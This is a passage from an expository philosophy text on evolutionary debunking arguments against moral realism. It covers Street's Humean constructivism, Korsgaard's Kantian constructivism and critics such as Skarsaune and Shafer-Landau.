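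Realists often say that people can hardly be wrong in thinking pain is bad. Street replies that its badness depends on attitudes. If a patient takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation in his broken leg, she thinks the sensation no longer gives him any reason to stop it. If the sensation counts as pain only while he dislikes it, then his dislike is part of what makes it bad. A realist could accept this and claim only that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. For example, a man who thinks he deserves his toothache is still suffering. That seems right, but it shows only that his pain is bad for him, and most moral disputes are about what people owe to one another.

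Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. Skarsaune takes a single normative claim and argues that, whether it is true or false, one side of the dilemma is tenable. Suppose, for example, that the claim is that pain is usually bad. If it is true, then evolution led animals to many correct judgements just by making injuries hurt, without selecting anyone for insight into value. If it is false, people are badly mistaken, and a theory that implies this isn't at fault. This may rescue realism as a theory, but it doesn't show anyone which of these situations she is in.

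### Humean constructivism

Street's alternative, which she calls Humean constructivism after David Hume, holds that whatever follows from a person's own evaluative standpoint is valuable for her. In one version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she does. Evolution and upbringing supplied the standpoint, but its accidental origin is not a defect because it doesn't have to match anything outside itself.

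On this view, people can still be wrong about their values. Luca was wrong about the honour rule even before he noticed a problem, because the rule conflicted with other things he valued. Stable values are those that would survive scrutiny in light of the person's other values and the facts.

This gives the most direct answer to the opening argument. Verdicts depend on the standpoint a person has at the time, and there is no further standard they could fail to meet. The same answer applies to Cohen's twins. If each twin's view about equality is really about what follows from his own standpoint, both can be right, and they do not hold the rival beliefs that premise 2 compares. But Cohen thought that people who tolerated inequality were wrong, not merely that they had a different starting point.

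The view has other serious problems. It implies that the consistent believer in honour killing has reason to kill, because his values are stable. In later work, Street accepts an even worse implication, that an ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. She thinks real people share many reasons because they share a human nature, but that shared nature is also an accident.

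This stability also lasts only as long as the person's standpoint does. If a drug makes a man indifferent to his children, and his indifference fits everything else he now cares about, he no longer has a reason to look after them. Street thinks it would not help to define "good" by the man's values before the drug, as Yudkowsky defines "right" by our present values, because he and his later self would then be talking past each other.

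*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises a problem about people whose values conflict. If a man judges both that he ought to report his cheating friend and that he ought not to, Street's view may imply that he has no reason to do either. That is hard to believe, since his trouble seems to be that he has a reason for each.

### Kantian constructivism

A Kantian constructivist agrees that value comes from the standpoint of people who value things, but holds that every such standpoint includes some of the same values. Korsgaard tried to show this by arguing that anyone who acts for reasons must value humanity. If she is right, upbringing determines whether somebody becomes a teacher or a Mafioso, but not whether the Mafioso's victims matter. Caligula and the lion-like moralists would both be committed to valuing humanity. Any set of values consistent with that commitment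 would be stable, and people could keep the rest of their values, which are accidental, with a clear conscience.

This would be the most reassuring answer if the argument worked, but it depends on the two doubtful steps in Korsgaard's derivation. Critics add that the position is unstable, because it looks like realism again if people have reason to value humanity whatever they care about. If that reason depends on what they care about, someone who cares about other things might not have it, which Korsgaard's derivation was meant to rule out.

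Any values that all agents share may also be too general to be useful. Shafer-Landau makes this point about purely formal principles, such as that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. These principles may owe nothing to evolution, but no particular moral view follows from them. Valuing humanity is more substantial, but a woman of thirty may still be unable to work out from it how much obedience matters. Some Humeans argue that all social beings share certain reasons, even if not every conceivable agent does.

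People's histories also shape which of these three views they prefer. Shafer-Landau points out that Street never asks whether some distorting influence shaped her own preference for constructivism, and one could ask the same about his preference. Cohen did try to address this kind of doubt as a student, when he worked through Quine's arguments while hoping they were wrong.
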